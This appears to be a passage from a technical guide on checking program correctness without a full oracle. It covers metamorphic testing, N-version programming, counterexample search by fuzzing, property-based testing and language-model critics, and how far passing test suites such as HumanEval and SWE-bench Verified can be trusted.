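For some programs, a tester can't easily check a single result. If a program reports the length of the shortest route between two towns, the tester can't tell from that number alone whether a shorter route exists. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest route from A to D must be as long as the shortest route from D to A. A rule like this, which relates the results of several runs of one program, is called a *metamorphic relation*, and checking programs against such rules is called *metamorphic testing*.

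Suppose a candidate always drives to the nearest town it has not yet visited:

```python
def route_length(roads, start, end):
    here, total, seen = start, 0, {start}
    while here != end:
        km, here = min((km, town) for town, km in roads[here].items()
                       if town not in seen)
        total += km
        seen.add(here)
    return total

roads = {"A": {"B": 1, "C": 3}, "B": {"A": 1, "D": 10},
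         "C": {"A": 3, "D": 4}, "D": {"B": 10, "C": 4}}
```

From A, the candidate goes to the nearest town, B (1 km), then takes the only onward road to D (10 km), and returns 11. From D back to A, it goes through C (4 km, then 3 km) and returns 7. The two results differ, so at least one is wrong, and the tester can reject the candidate without knowing the length of the shortest route.

The relation must follow from the specification. If the map includes one-way streets, the two distances can differ, and the check will reject correct programs. The check can also miss errors that affect both runs equally, such as returning 0 for every pair of towns.

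Barr and colleagues use the exponential function as an example. For any number a, e^a · e^(−a) = 1, so a tester can multiply a program's results for 0.3 and −0.3 and check that the product is 1, allowing for rounding error. This catches many mistakes in the calculation, but it would not catch a program that computed 2^x instead, because 2^0.3 · 2^(−0.3) is also 1. The tester could catch that mistake by also checking that the result for 1 is about 2.718.

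The relations can also be stated without formulas. Researchers have tested web search engines, whose correct results nobody can list, by checking that a search for pages containing either of two terms finds at least as many pages as a search for one of them. For programs whose results vary from run to run, testers can compare averages or other statistics instead of individual results. Testers usually work out the relations by hand after inspecting the program's code, and Barr and colleagues call automating this step the method's biggest challenge.

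### Agreement among independent programs

If no single program can be trusted, a tester can collect several written to the same specification and take the majority answer as the expected one. Engineers have used this idea, called *N-version programming*, to keep systems running when one version fails. It is appealing because if two programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million.

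Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the project with each other. The programs had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, a task that came from an aerospace company. The researchers had fixed ambiguities in the specification that caused trouble in an earlier experiment. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set would have filtered out mistakes the programs had in common.

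Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 values per run with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Individually, the students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Yet on some inputs, as many as eight programs failed.

Every program succeeded on more than 99% of the inputs. By a rough calculation, even if each had failed independently on a full 1%, the chance of eight or more failing together at least once in a million tests would have been about one in 5,000. Ganssle, an engineer who writes about embedded systems, quotes the paper's conclusion that, for this problem, the model of independent failures "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level".

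Knight and Leveson had expected some joint failures, because people tend to make mistakes in the same difficult parts of a problem, such as boundary cases. When they asked the students which parts had been most difficult, the answers were strikingly similar. Two programs that fail on the same input may give different wrong answers, so comparing all 241 values would still expose some joint failures. But the final output is a single yes or no, so two programs that both get it wrong must give the same answer.

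The experiment covered only one problem and used student programmers, and supporters of N-version programming criticized it. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of describing the experiment incorrectly. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that for software that must almost never fail, no experiment can establish that separately written versions fail independently. Voting may still improve on a single program, but nobody can calculate the improvement by multiplying the versions' failure rates.

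Until recently, writing a program several times was so expensive that the method was largely limited to safety-critical systems. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with the method again. But versions from a single model come from the same training, so there is even less reason to expect their mistakes to be independent than there was with programs written by 27 students.

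### What disagreement can prove

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, show what a judge can still conclude from such versions. Let f be the correct function for a task, and let X be an input drawn at random from those the program is likely to meet. Draw two programs, Π₁ and Π₂, independently from the same model. The paper defines two probabilities:

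error: E = P(Π₁(X) ≠ f(X))

incoherence: I = P(Π₁(X) ≠ Π₂(X))

Measuring E requires the correct answers, but measuring I requires only running the programs. The two are connected by the inequality

I ≤ 2E, or equivalently E ≥ I/2

If two programs return different results for the same input X, at least one of them differs from the correct result, f(X). Each program is wrong with probability E, so the probability that at least one is wrong is at most 2E. The programs therefore disagree with probability at most 2E. If two programs from a model disagree 12% of the time, the model's error rate on that task is at least 6%.

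The bound is only a lower bound on the error rate, and programs that always agree can have any error rate, including 100%. Suppose a quarter of the inputs to `largest` are lists of negative numbers, and a model writes the faulty version half the time and a correct one otherwise. The error rate is then one-eighth. Two programs disagree when one is faulty, the other is correct and the list contains only negative numbers, which also has probability one-eighth, so the lower bound is one-sixteenth. If the model instead writes the faulty version every time, the error rate doubles to a quarter, but the disagreement rate and the lower bound both fall to zero.

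Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models available in mid-2025 on two collections of short Python tasks, MBPP and HumanEval. They drew ten programs per task from each model and ran them on 1,000 inputs. The programs disagreed on at least one input in about two-thirds of the tasks where the model made errors. Tasks with no disagreement still had an average error of 19% on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% over all tasks. Disagreement also gave only a loose lower bound on error. On MBPP, the average disagreement of 12% guarantees an average error of at least 6%, a fifth of the actual 30%.

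The researchers varied the settings for one of the models, GPT-4o. Drawing 50 programs per task instead of ten raised the share of faulty MBPP tasks they detected from 72% to 81%. Running 10,000 inputs instead of 100 raised it only from 68% to 74%. Making the model choose words more randomly helped most, raising detection from 54% to 81%. The main obstacle seems to have been too little variety among the programs, rather than too few inputs.

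The paper also claims that the method raises no false alarms, which follows from the inequality because I must be zero when E is. But the proof assumes that each input has exactly one correct output. Where several outputs are acceptable, such as the same knapsack items in a different order, two correct programs can disagree. An ambiguous specification can also make two reasonable programs disagree, and that disagreement is useful because it shows where the specification needs work.

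People also use agreement to choose among many candidate programs, but disagreement is safer to act on. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a delay and the crew relied on backup procedures. A judge of code can similarly treat disagreement as a reason to fall back on another check. At least one of the programs is wrong on the input where they disagree, and that input is often small enough for a person to work out the correct output.

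## How to search for counterexamples

A critic who suspects that a candidate is wrong still has to find an input that makes it fail. For `largest`, any list of negative numbers does. In a more carefully written program, the failing inputs may be so rare that a person trying examples by hand would never find one. Testers have long used automatic methods to look for such inputs, and language models have recently become useful critics too.

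### Random inputs

The simplest method is to generate allowed inputs at random, run the candidate on each and compare the result with an oracle. Contest programmers call this a *stress test*. For the knapsack candidate, `best_value`, the oracle can be the slow `reference` program from the previous section:

```python
import random

def random_case():
    n = random.randint(1, 8)
    items = [(random.randint(1, 10), random.randint(1, 10))
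             for _ in range(n)]
    return random.randint(1, 20), items

random.seed(1)
for _ in range(10_000):
    capacity, items = random_case()
    if best_value(capacity, items) != reference(capacity, items):
        print(capacity, items)
        break
```

The generator makes at most eight items so that `reference` stays fast, and the fixed seed lets anyone repeat the search.

If a fraction p of the generated inputs expose a mistake, n independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure, the critic needs about 3/p inputs. For `largest`, one in 1,024 lists of ten numbers exposes the mistake, so the critic needs about 3,000 lists. If the generator instead picks each length from 1 to 10 equally often, p rises to about one in ten, because short lists often contain only negative numbers. The critic then needs 29 lists.

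When small inputs can expose a mistake, the critic can try all of them. With a capacity of at most 3 kg, exactly two items, and weights and values from 1 to 3, there are 3 × 9² = 243 knapsack inputs. One of them has a capacity of 2 kg and lists a 1 kg item worth $1 before a 2 kg item worth $2. Both items are worth $1 per kilogram, so the candidate takes the first one listed. The 2 kg item then no longer fits, and the candidate returns 1 instead of 2.

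Random search is the right choice for a fast program with a trusted reference. It works badly when a failure depends on one exact value or on an unusual structure. It also rarely produces the largest allowed input, so the critic should add extreme cases deliberately.

### Property-based testing and shrinking

In *property-based testing*, the tester writes a property and describes the allowed inputs, and a library generates the inputs and runs the test. QuickCheck, a library for the language Haskell, popularized the method in 2000. Hypothesis does the same job for Python:

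```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.lists(st.integers(), min_size=1))
def test_largest(xs):
    m = largest(xs)
    assert m in xs and all(x <= m for x in xs)
```

The line that begins with `@given` describes the inputs for which H is true, and the assertion is P. Hypothesis generates 100 inputs by default. If only one generated input in 1,000 exposes a mistake, about nine in ten such runs will miss it, so raising the number is often worthwhile.

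When the test fails, the library simplifies the failing input, which is called *shrinking*. Suppose the first failure is `[-812, -44, -7, -390]`. A shrinker might proceed like this:

- It drops the first two numbers. `[-7, -390]` still fails, so it keeps the shorter list.
- It drops the last number. `[-7]` still fails.
- It replaces −7 with 0. `[0]` passes, so it undoes the change.
- It replaces −7 with −1. `[-1]` still fails, and the shrinker finds nothing simpler that does.

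A programmer who sees `[-1]` will suspect negative numbers at once, and the judge has less to check. But shrinking doesn't always reach the smallest failing input. In the 9 kg knapsack case, removing any one of the four items makes the failure disappear. A shrinker that could only remove items would stop there, even though a two-item failing case exists.

Property-based testing is useful when code has no reference implementation but its specification implies a rule, such as "decoding undoes encoding". It also works with a reference implementation, since the assertion can compare the two programs' outputs. Most of the tester's effort goes into finding a strong property and describing the inputs.

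### Coverage-guided fuzzing

*Fuzzing* means feeding a program large numbers of random or damaged inputs and watching for crashes. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which *branches* each input reaches, a branch being one of the ways the program can go at a decision point. The search runs in a loop:

1. The fuzzer takes an input from its collection, which at first contains a few samples from the tester.
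2. It makes a copy and changes the copy at random, for example by altering a byte.
3. It runs the program on the copy.
4. If the program crashes, the fuzzer reports the input. If the copy reaches a new branch, the fuzzer adds it to the collection.

Suppose a program crashes only on files that begin with the letters RIFF, and it checks the letters one at a time. Four random bytes spell RIFF about once in 4.3 billion attempts. A fuzzer that starts from some other file and changes one of the first four bytes at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting the first letter right. When it does, the program runs a new branch, so the fuzzer saves the file and continues from there, getting all four letters in about 4,000 attempts. But if the program compares the four bytes in a single step, a file with three correct letters runs no new code, so the fuzzer doesn't save it and can't build up the match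 letter by letter.

Coverage also gives little guidance when the program's whole approach is wrong. With a capacity of 3 kg and two items that weigh 1 kg and 5 kg, `best_value` takes the first item, skips the second, and returns the right answer. That one run covers both outcomes of the program's only decision. No later input can reach a new branch, so the fuzzer searches at random from then on.

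Fuzzing works well for programs that read complicated input, such as compilers, databases and software that opens untrusted files. To catch wrong answers as well as crashes, the tester can add an assertion that compares the result with an oracle. A wrong answer then crashes the program, and the fuzzer reports it.

### Symbolic execution

*Symbolic execution* can find the exact values that random changes miss. The tool runs the program with unknowns in place of the input and notes what must be true of them for the program to take each path. For a list of two numbers, `[a, b]`, the faulty `largest` has four paths:

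| First number | Second number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a > 0 | b > a | b |
| a > 0 | b ≤ a | a |
| a ≤ 0 | b > 0 | b |
| a ≤ 0 | b ≤ 0 | 0 |

The tool then passes each row to a *solver*, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions. Here, the conditions are that a and b satisfy the row and break the property. No such values exist in the rows where a number is positive. When neither number is positive, the result is 0, and the property fails if neither a nor b is 0. The solver can return a = −1 and b = −1 as a counterexample. The tool has also checked every other list of two numbers without running the code on each one.

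Symbolic execution becomes difficult when there are many paths. Each additional list element doubles the number of paths, so a list of 20 numbers has about a million. Solvers also handle some kinds of arithmetic poorly, and the tool needs a model of anything outside the program, such as a network. Symbolic execution is therefore best for short pieces of code in which a rare, exact condition could trigger the failure. KLEE, which Cadar, Dunbar and Engler presented in 2008, is a well-known tool of this kind.

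### Language models as critics

A person who reads `best_value` can see that it ignores leftover space and can build an input that makes it fail for that reason. Sinha and colleagues released REFUTE in February 2025 to measure whether language models could do the same.

The researchers wanted wrong programs that were hard to break. After removing problems that were awkward to grade, they dropped 92 easy ones and chose one wrong Codeforces submission for each of the remaining 403. They preferred submissions that had passed all of the organisers' tests before another contestant hacked them. They then had a model write a random input generator for each problem from its statement alone. These generators broke 58 of the programs in at most a minute of running. The researchers removed those 58, along with 21 whose authors had planted an error to bait hackers. The remaining 324 programs had typically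 passed 17 tests before failing.

The best result came from OpenAI's o3-mini (high), which found counterexamples for only 8.9% of the programs after seeing three worked examples. An agent that could run code up to ten times reached at most 8.6%. On programs that passed the organisers' tests but were later hacked, the two best models succeeded about 4% of the time.

Yet Sinha and colleagues estimated that o3-mini (high) could solve about 48% of the same problems from scratch. They did not measure this directly. Codeforces rates contestants and problems on one scale, and a contestant rated r should solve a problem rated p with probability

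1 / (1 + 10^((p − r)/400))

With a rating of 2130, o3-mini has an even chance of solving a problem rated 2130 and a one-in-eleven chance of solving one rated 2530. The 48% is the average of these chances over the benchmark's problems.

These results are evidence against the common belief that checking an answer is easier than producing one, which is partly why people hope models can improve by reviewing their own work. A computer can usually confirm a proposed counterexample in seconds, but finding one requires a search. Knowing how to solve the problem may not help much with that search, because a correct program gives the right answer for any input but doesn't show which input to try. When the researchers also gave o3-mini (high) a correct program, its success rate rose only from 8.6% to 9.3%, and DeepSeek R1's fell from 5.8% to 4.6%.

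The researchers chose wrong programs whose errors had escaped many tests, and they removed the ones that a blind search could break. A less selective collection would have produced a smaller gap, so the result doesn't show that checking is generally harder than solving.

### What newer models can do

By 2026, models were much better at this task. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) built an agent that searches for inputs that make submissions fail. The submissions had passed a weaker set of tests but failed the official one. The agent first runs small experiments on a submission to check for suspected bugs, then writes a program that generates the input. With DeepSeek V3.2, it broke 65% of the submissions, but only 24% when the researchers turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning.

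The agent also has a specialised method for programs that compare long texts by *hash*, a short number computed from each text. Such a program wrongly treats two different texts as identical if they have the same hash. Random inputs almost never contain such a pair, so the agent constructs one mathematically. Only about 0.4% of the submissions were vulnerable to this attack, and it broke all of them.

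The nearest successor to REFUTE is UOJ-Bench, which Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built from submissions to the Universal Online Judge, a contest site. Its "hard" counterexample set contains 1,046 programs that passed the site's standard tests before a user found an input that broke them. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 broke 67% of these programs in a single attempt, without running any code. The highest score in the paper's comparison was 77%.

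UOJ-Bench uses different submissions from REFUTE. It also accepts inputs that make a program crash or run too long, whereas REFUTE contained only programs that gave wrong answers. Still, the hard set resembles the hacked programs for which the best models of early 2025 found counterexamples about 4% of the time, and the difference in submissions is unlikely to explain most of the gap in results.

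Running code also helped more than it had in REFUTE. On Deng and colleagues' two benchmarks, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, found counterexamples for 16% of the faulty programs without tools and 41% with them.

A judge should require an input that makes a program fail before calling it wrong, as the same model's results show. Without tools, the model called about 87% of the faulty UOJ-Bench programs wrong, but it found a failing input for only 17% of the easy ones and 11% of the hard ones. Every program in these sets is faulty, so calling them all wrong would score 100%. Deng and colleagues therefore made a second benchmark, USACO-Judge, with 900 programs, a third of them correct. The model's verdicts on that benchmark were right about 65% of the time, no better than calling every program wrong.

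### Property tests written by models

Unlike contest problems, ordinary software often has no precise specification or trusted solution, so a model critic must first work out what the code is meant to do. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had Claude Opus 4.1 read 100 Python packages, infer properties from the code and its documentation, and test them with Hypothesis. The model was to test only properties that the developers claimed the code had, and to review each failure before reporting it.

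It produced 984 bug reports. Two of the researchers examined a sample of 50 and judged 56% to be valid and 32% to be worth sending to the maintainers. The two often disagreed when they first judged the reports separately, so these percentages depend on debatable judgements. The researchers sent five bugs to the packages' developers, who merged fixes for three. One was in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, where a function that should return only non-negative random numbers sometimes returned negative ones.

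Another report concerned a function that calculates the date of Easter. The model had tested the property that Easter falls on a Sunday, and the function returned other weekdays for the Julian calendar. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function was working across two calendars. The specification didn't include the property, even though it sounded obviously right.

The researchers put the cost at $9.93 per valid bug. That may be too low, because they sampled only from the 80% of reports that a model had ranked highest. If none of the other 20% were valid, the cost would be about $12.40.

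Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) give better evidence from maintainers in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*. They ran the same tool with the newer Claude Opus 5 on ten programs, including compilers and databases, and sent 180 reports. Maintainers had confirmed 109, rejected three and not yet replied to the rest. Of the confirmed bugs, 65 were new and 44 duplicated other people's reports. For the four Python packages among the ten (JAX, PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang), maintainers confirmed 80 of 116 reports, and 38 of those 80 were new.

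Another model first discarded likely mistakes, and people then read and reproduced every remaining bug before reporting it. The raw failures were much less reliable, and only nine of 30 in a separate sample from the tool's tests were real bugs. The judge therefore needs to check that a failing property test written by a model has found a real bug before treating it as a counterexample.

One new test concerned cronie, a program that runs jobs at set times. According to its manual, `*/2` in the weekday field means every second day from Sunday, so a job with that setting should never run on a Monday. The model wrote a 92-line Python version of the manual's rules and compared its output with that of a cronie tool that lists upcoming runs. The tool also listed a run at midnight on a Monday.

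Nothing crashed in that case, and only 24 of the 180 reported bugs were crashes, unhandled errors or programs that hung. Fuzzers built for particular kinds of software found other failures. In 12 hours on two compilers, a fuzzer called MetaMut found 23 crashes and the model-written tests found four, with none in common.

### Test suites for contest problems

A critic usually looks for inputs that break one candidate program, but the same methods can produce a test suite for judging many. *AutoCode (2025)* describes a method for contest problems that tries every small input, adds large random and extreme inputs, builds inputs that make slow programs run as long as possible, and discards any input the validator rejects.

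Models were worse at catching slow programs than incorrect ones. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems? (2025)*, Qwen3-32B scored 52 out of 100 against programs with wrong answers and 21 against programs that exceeded the time limit. To catch a slow program, a test needs an input designed around that program's particular weakness.

The measured quality of the resulting test suites depends on the wrong programs used to evaluate them. Shi and colleagues found that tests from the older CodeContests collection rejected 76% of wrong programs on problems with a single correct output. A later version of the collection rejected 86%, and adding the agent's attacks raised this to 96%. But the agent had targeted wrong programs from the same collection, so the tests might miss a larger share of new ones. *Step 3.5 Flash (2026)* reports that a suite for 53 Codeforces problems,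 built using stress tests, caught 92% of a selection of failed submissions.

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, obtained a much lower figure, with even the best methods for generating tests catching only about 60% of wrong programs. They recorded which tests each wrong program fails and measured the methods against a small set of programs whose patterns of failure were independent of one another. In an ordinary collection, many programs share the same mistake, so a single test that catches it can raise the score a great deal.

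### Which search to run first

The first tests to run are every small input and a few extreme ones, followed by a comparison with a reference implementation on random inputs. For a short program, these tests take a few minutes of computing and require no analysis of the code. If they find no counterexample, the next step is to have a model that can run code read the candidate and design an input around a suspected weakness. When there is no reference, property tests should be written from the documentation. A coverage-guided fuzzer is worth adding if the program reads complicated files or text, as is symbolic execution if a short piece of code contains a rare, exact condition.

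How long to search depends on the rarest failure that would matter. To have a 95% chance of catching a failure that affects one in 100,000 generated inputs, the critic needs about 300,000 runs, which take five minutes at a millisecond each. For fuzzing, a practical sign to stop is that the runs rarely reach new branches. When hunting for bugs, Naziri and colleagues allowed an hour on one processor core for each feature's tests.

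After running one search method, trying a different one is usually a better use of time than running the first for longer. In REFUTE, random search did not raise o3-mini's overall score, but it broke 6% of the programs that the model's other attempts had failed to break. The compiler fuzzers also found crashes that the property tests had missed.

A search that finds nothing needs as careful a record as one that succeeds. Besides the details recorded for every ruling, the critic should note the generator's code, the seed, the running time, the number of inputs that actually ran, and every kind of input that the search left out. One database test from Naziri and colleagues discards any query that the server rejects, so it cannot detect when the server wrongly rejects a valid one. In another case, the model found and reported a failure in a PyTorch function, but its final test no longer generated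 the inputs that caused the failure, so anyone who later ran only that test would have seen it pass.

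## How much a passed test suite is worth

If a critic searches for a counterexample and finds none, the candidate has passed every test but may still be wrong. How much the judge should trust it depends on the tests and on how likely the candidate was to be correct before anyone ran them.

### What passing runs imply about the failure rate

The formula for planning a random search, (1 − p)^n, also gives an upper bound on the failure rate p once a program has passed n independent random tests. The tester works out how large p would have to be for a clean run to have only a 5% chance:

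(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 passes the bound is 3/300, or 1%, and after 3,000 passes it is 0.1%. Statisticians call this a 95% upper bound because if the true failure rate were any higher, more than 95% of test runs of that length would have exposed a failure. The probability that the rate is below 1% after 300 passes also depends on how good the program was likely to be before testing, so it is not necessarily 95%.

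The bound covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. The faulty `largest` has about a 75% chance of passing all 300 tests on random lists of ten numbers. If it passes, the tester can correctly report that it fails on at most 1% of such lists, since the real figure is about 0.1%. But someone who uses it on lists of Siberian winter temperatures, all of them negative, gets a wrong answer every time.

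The runs must also be independent of each other and of the code. Three hundred tests of nearly the same case give little more evidence than one. If a programmer fixes the code after a failure and reruns the same 300 inputs, the bound no longer holds, because the programmer changed the code until it passed them. A fresh set of inputs restores the bound. No such formula exists for hand-picked tests, although a few well-chosen ones, such as `[-5, -2]` for `largest`, can be better evidence.

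Even a tiny failure rate does not mean that the code is correct. Suppose the specification asks for the absolute value of any 32-bit whole number, and a candidate in the language Java computes it in 32 bits. The lowest such number is −2,147,483,648, but the highest is only 2,147,483,647, so the right answer does not fit and Java returns the negative number unchanged. The candidate is wrong on exactly one of 2^32 inputs, or about 4.3 billion. A million random tests have only a 0.02% chance of including that input:

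1,000,000 / 2^32 ≈ 0.0002

A tester who always tries the extreme values would find the fault at once. Trying every input would also find it, in about 72 minutes at a million runs per second. Random testing would need almost 13 billion runs for a 95% chance of finding the fault, three times as many as trying each input once.

### How likely a passing candidate is to be correct

A judge usually wants to know whether one candidate is correct. If the candidate passes the tests, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is correct from three numbers: the share of candidates that are correct, the share of correct ones that pass, and the share of wrong ones that pass. The table applies the rule to two hypothetical tasks. In both, 95% of correct candidates pass, and the other 5% fail because of faults in the tests.

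| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Correct candidates | 6,000 (60%) | 100 (1%) |
| Correct candidates that pass | 5,700 | 95 |
| Wrong candidates | 4,000 | 9,900 |
| Wrong candidates that pass | 800 (20%) | 495 (5%) |
| All candidates that pass | 6,500 | 590 |
| Chance that a passing candidate is correct | 5,700 / 6,500 ≈ 0.88 | 95 / 590 ≈ 0.16 |

The tests for the harder task are much better, accepting only 5% of wrong candidates instead of 20%. But about five in six candidates that pass them are wrong, because so few candidates were correct to begin with.

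The same calculation is shorter in odds. A pass multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by the pass rate of correct candidates divided by the pass rate of wrong ones. On the harder task that factor is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, which raises the odds from 1:99 to 19:99. For a passing candidate to be as likely to be correct as on the easier task, the tests could accept only about one in 740 wrong candidates.

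The share of wrong candidates that pass is easy to confuse with the share of passing candidates that are wrong. On the easier task, the first is 20% and the second is 12%. Most of the studies discussed below measure the second, which depends on the model that wrote the code as well as on the tests.

### Generating many candidates and keeping one

Many systems have a model write candidates until one passes the tests, then return that one. On the harder task, the first candidate to pass has a 16% chance of being correct, however many the model writes. With 100 candidates, the chance that at least one passes is 99.8%, so the system will nearly always appear to have solved the task. If the model cannot solve a task at all, every candidate that passes is wrong.

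Extra attempts help a model find a correct program, but they don't make a passing program more trustworthy. They also let the model pass the tests on tasks it can hardly solve, where a passing program is least likely to be correct. A system that makes many attempts therefore needs much stricter tests than one that makes a single attempt.

A second test suite can help. If it also accepts 5% of wrong candidates and 95% of correct ones, and its errors are independent of the first suite's, a candidate on the harder task that passes both is correct with probability 0.78. The second pass adds nothing if both suites overlook the same mistakes, or if the model has already seen the second suite and fitted its code to it.

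### Coverage and mutation score

Applying Bayes' rule requires knowing the share of wrong candidates that a test suite accepts, and programmers rarely know it. They more often rely on measures of the suite itself, most commonly *line coverage*, the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. *Branch coverage* is the share of its branches that the tests take.

Low coverage is a useful warning, because a test cannot expose a mistake in a line it never runs, but high coverage is much weaker evidence. The single test `assert largest([3, 1, 2]) == 3` runs every line of the faulty function and both outcomes of its `if`, yet the function passes. Coverage would still be 100% if the programmer deleted the expected answer and just called the function. Coverage also does not reveal missing code, such as the comparison of different combinations that the knapsack candidate never makes.

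A *mutation score* measures whether the tests notice mistakes. A tool makes copies of a program, called *mutants*, each with one small deliberate change, and runs the tests on every copy. If a test fails, it has "killed" the mutant, and the score is the share of mutants killed. Here is a correct version of `largest`:

```python
def largest(xs):
    best = xs[0]
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
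            best = x
    return best
```

The table shows what four mutants return for two tests:

| Change | `[3, 1, 2]`, expecting 3 | `[-5, -2]`, expecting −2 |
|---|---|---|
| `x > best` becomes `x < best` | 1, killed | −5, killed |
| `best = xs[0]` becomes `best = 0` | 3, survives | 0, killed |
| `return best` becomes `return xs[0]` | 3, survives | −5, killed |
| `x > best` becomes `x >= best` | 3, survives | −2, survives |

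The last mutant returns the right answer for every list, so no test can kill it, and the tester should leave it out of the score. The test with `[3, 1, 2]` has complete coverage but kills only one of the other three. The test with `[-5, -2]` kills all three.

In a large program, it can be hard to tell which surviving mutants are harmless. A more serious limitation is that the score measures how well the tests detect small changes to the program, not whether the program is correct. If a programmer misreads "largest" as "furthest from zero" in both the function and its tests, the tests might kill every mutant even though the function is wrong.

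In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) raised the average number of tests per task in HumanEval from 9.6 to 764.1. GPT-4 wrote one program for each of the 164 tasks. Of these programs, 145 passed the original tests but only 125 passed the enlarged set, so the original tests had accepted 20 wrong programs.

The researchers then looked for smaller sets of tests that each kept one strength of the large set. A set with the same branch coverage, at 11.3 tests per task, caught only four of the 20 wrong programs. A set of about the same size that killed the same mutants caught nine. A set of 13.8 tests per task that caught every wrong program written by other models caught 16. Selecting tests by the real mistakes of other models worked much better than selecting them by branch coverage or killed mutants.

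### Early measurements of false acceptance

Checking programs that passed their tests more closely shows directly how often tests accept wrong code. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes how researchers chose 50 contest problems that a model had apparently solved, with up to a million attempts per problem, and read one accepted program for each. The problems had an average of 12.4 tests each, and 62% of the programs were wrong. One cause was that the researchers could not collect the long tests that Codeforces shortens on its public pages.

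Similar checks found that 60% of accepted programs were wrong on APPS, another collection of programming problems, and 30% on HumanEval. The model made only 10,000 attempts per problem on APPS and 200 on HumanEval. According to the paper, fewer attempts tend to lower the share of accepted programs that are wrong, so both percentages might have been higher with a million attempts.

To strengthen the contest tests, the researchers made new inputs by altering existing ones, such as by changing a number by one or swapping characters. They also removed problems that had too few tests, or whose tests all had the same answer, so that a program couldn't pass by always printing "YES". The average rose to 203.7 tests per problem, and the share of accepted programs that were wrong fell to 4%. That is two programs out of 50, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%. Another 42%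 gave correct answers but were too slow for the contest's limits. Altering ordinary inputs does little to expose slow programs.

Added tests can be wrong, and unless researchers check for this, they will count correct programs as failures. The AlphaCode researchers kept a new input only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output. This protects well against a mistake in any one solution but less well against mistakes that many programmers share, as Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests.

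HumanEval has one reference program for each of its 164 tasks. Liu and colleagues wrote their own versions and, by comparing the two, found defects in 18 of the originals. One, meant to check dates, rejected 31 December 1999 because it was missing a pair of brackets, and none of the original tests had exposed the error. The researchers also wrote explicit input conditions for 83 tasks, so that a program could not fail on an input that the task did not allow.

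### Strengthening the tests for real software

Tests in real software projects were often written to check one particular change. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for coding agents, uses such tests for 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task describes a problem that the project's developers have already fixed, and the agent has to write its own patch. The benchmark accepts the patch if it passes tests that the developers supplied with their fix, but the developers had no reason to foresee all the ways somebody else's patch might go wrong.

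Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened these tests using a two-stage method with the help of GPT-5. They then reran patches from the 30 agents that ranked highest on the benchmark's leaderboard at the end of 2025.

The coverage stage looks for relevant code that the tests do not run:

1. The model reads the problem description, the developers' patch and the original tests, and writes additional tests.
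2. It loosens any test that depends on incidental details of the developers' patch, such as the exact wording of an error message.
3. A program finds the lines that affect the changed code or depend on it, within the same function or class.
4. The model writes tests for any of those lines that have not yet run.

The mutation stage looks for mistakes that the tests run but do not notice:

1. The model writes up to two patches per task that are meant to be wrong but still pass the original tests.
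2. Three models vote on whether each patch concerns the reported problem and whether it behaves in the same way as the developers' patch.
3. If a wrong patch passes the tests from the coverage stage, the model writes a test that rejects it but accepts the developers' patch.
4. If a patch that behaves correctly fails, the model loosens the test responsible.

One task concerned a program that reads files of astronomical data and should treat capital and small letters the same, including in the word "NO", which marks a missing value. A deliberately wrong patch recognised only "NO" and "no". It passed because the existing tests used only those two spellings. A test with "No" would expose the error.

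The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that the benchmark had accepted (19.78%), including at least one patch in 251 of the 500 tasks. The model's initial tests overturned patches in 190 tasks. Adding tests for unexecuted lines raised this to 198, and the mutation stage, which added tests aimed at the deliberately wrong patches, raised it to 251. As in Liu and colleagues' experiment, checking for plausible mistakes helped more than running more of the code.

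Thirty agents each attempted 500 tasks, and 3,959 of the 15,000 attempts failed the original tests. Another 2,184 passed those tests but failed later. If all of these patches were wrong, the original tests accepted roughly 36% of all wrong patches. On the same assumption, 59% of the attempts were correct, which is close to the figure for the easier task in the table above, and a patch that passed the original tests had a probability of about 0.80 of being correct.

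The agents' scores fell by an average of 14.56 percentage points. The leading agent, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview moved from second to first with 65.4%, and an agent built by Sonar rose from eighth to second.

All 30 agents changed rank, but many had started so close together that a few overturned patches could reorder them. Four had an identical score of 71.2%, and many others were less than a point apart. The correlation between the old and new rankings was still about 0.8, where 1 would mean no change. Larger moves are more informative, such as when an earlier version of TRAE fell from seventh to 18th.

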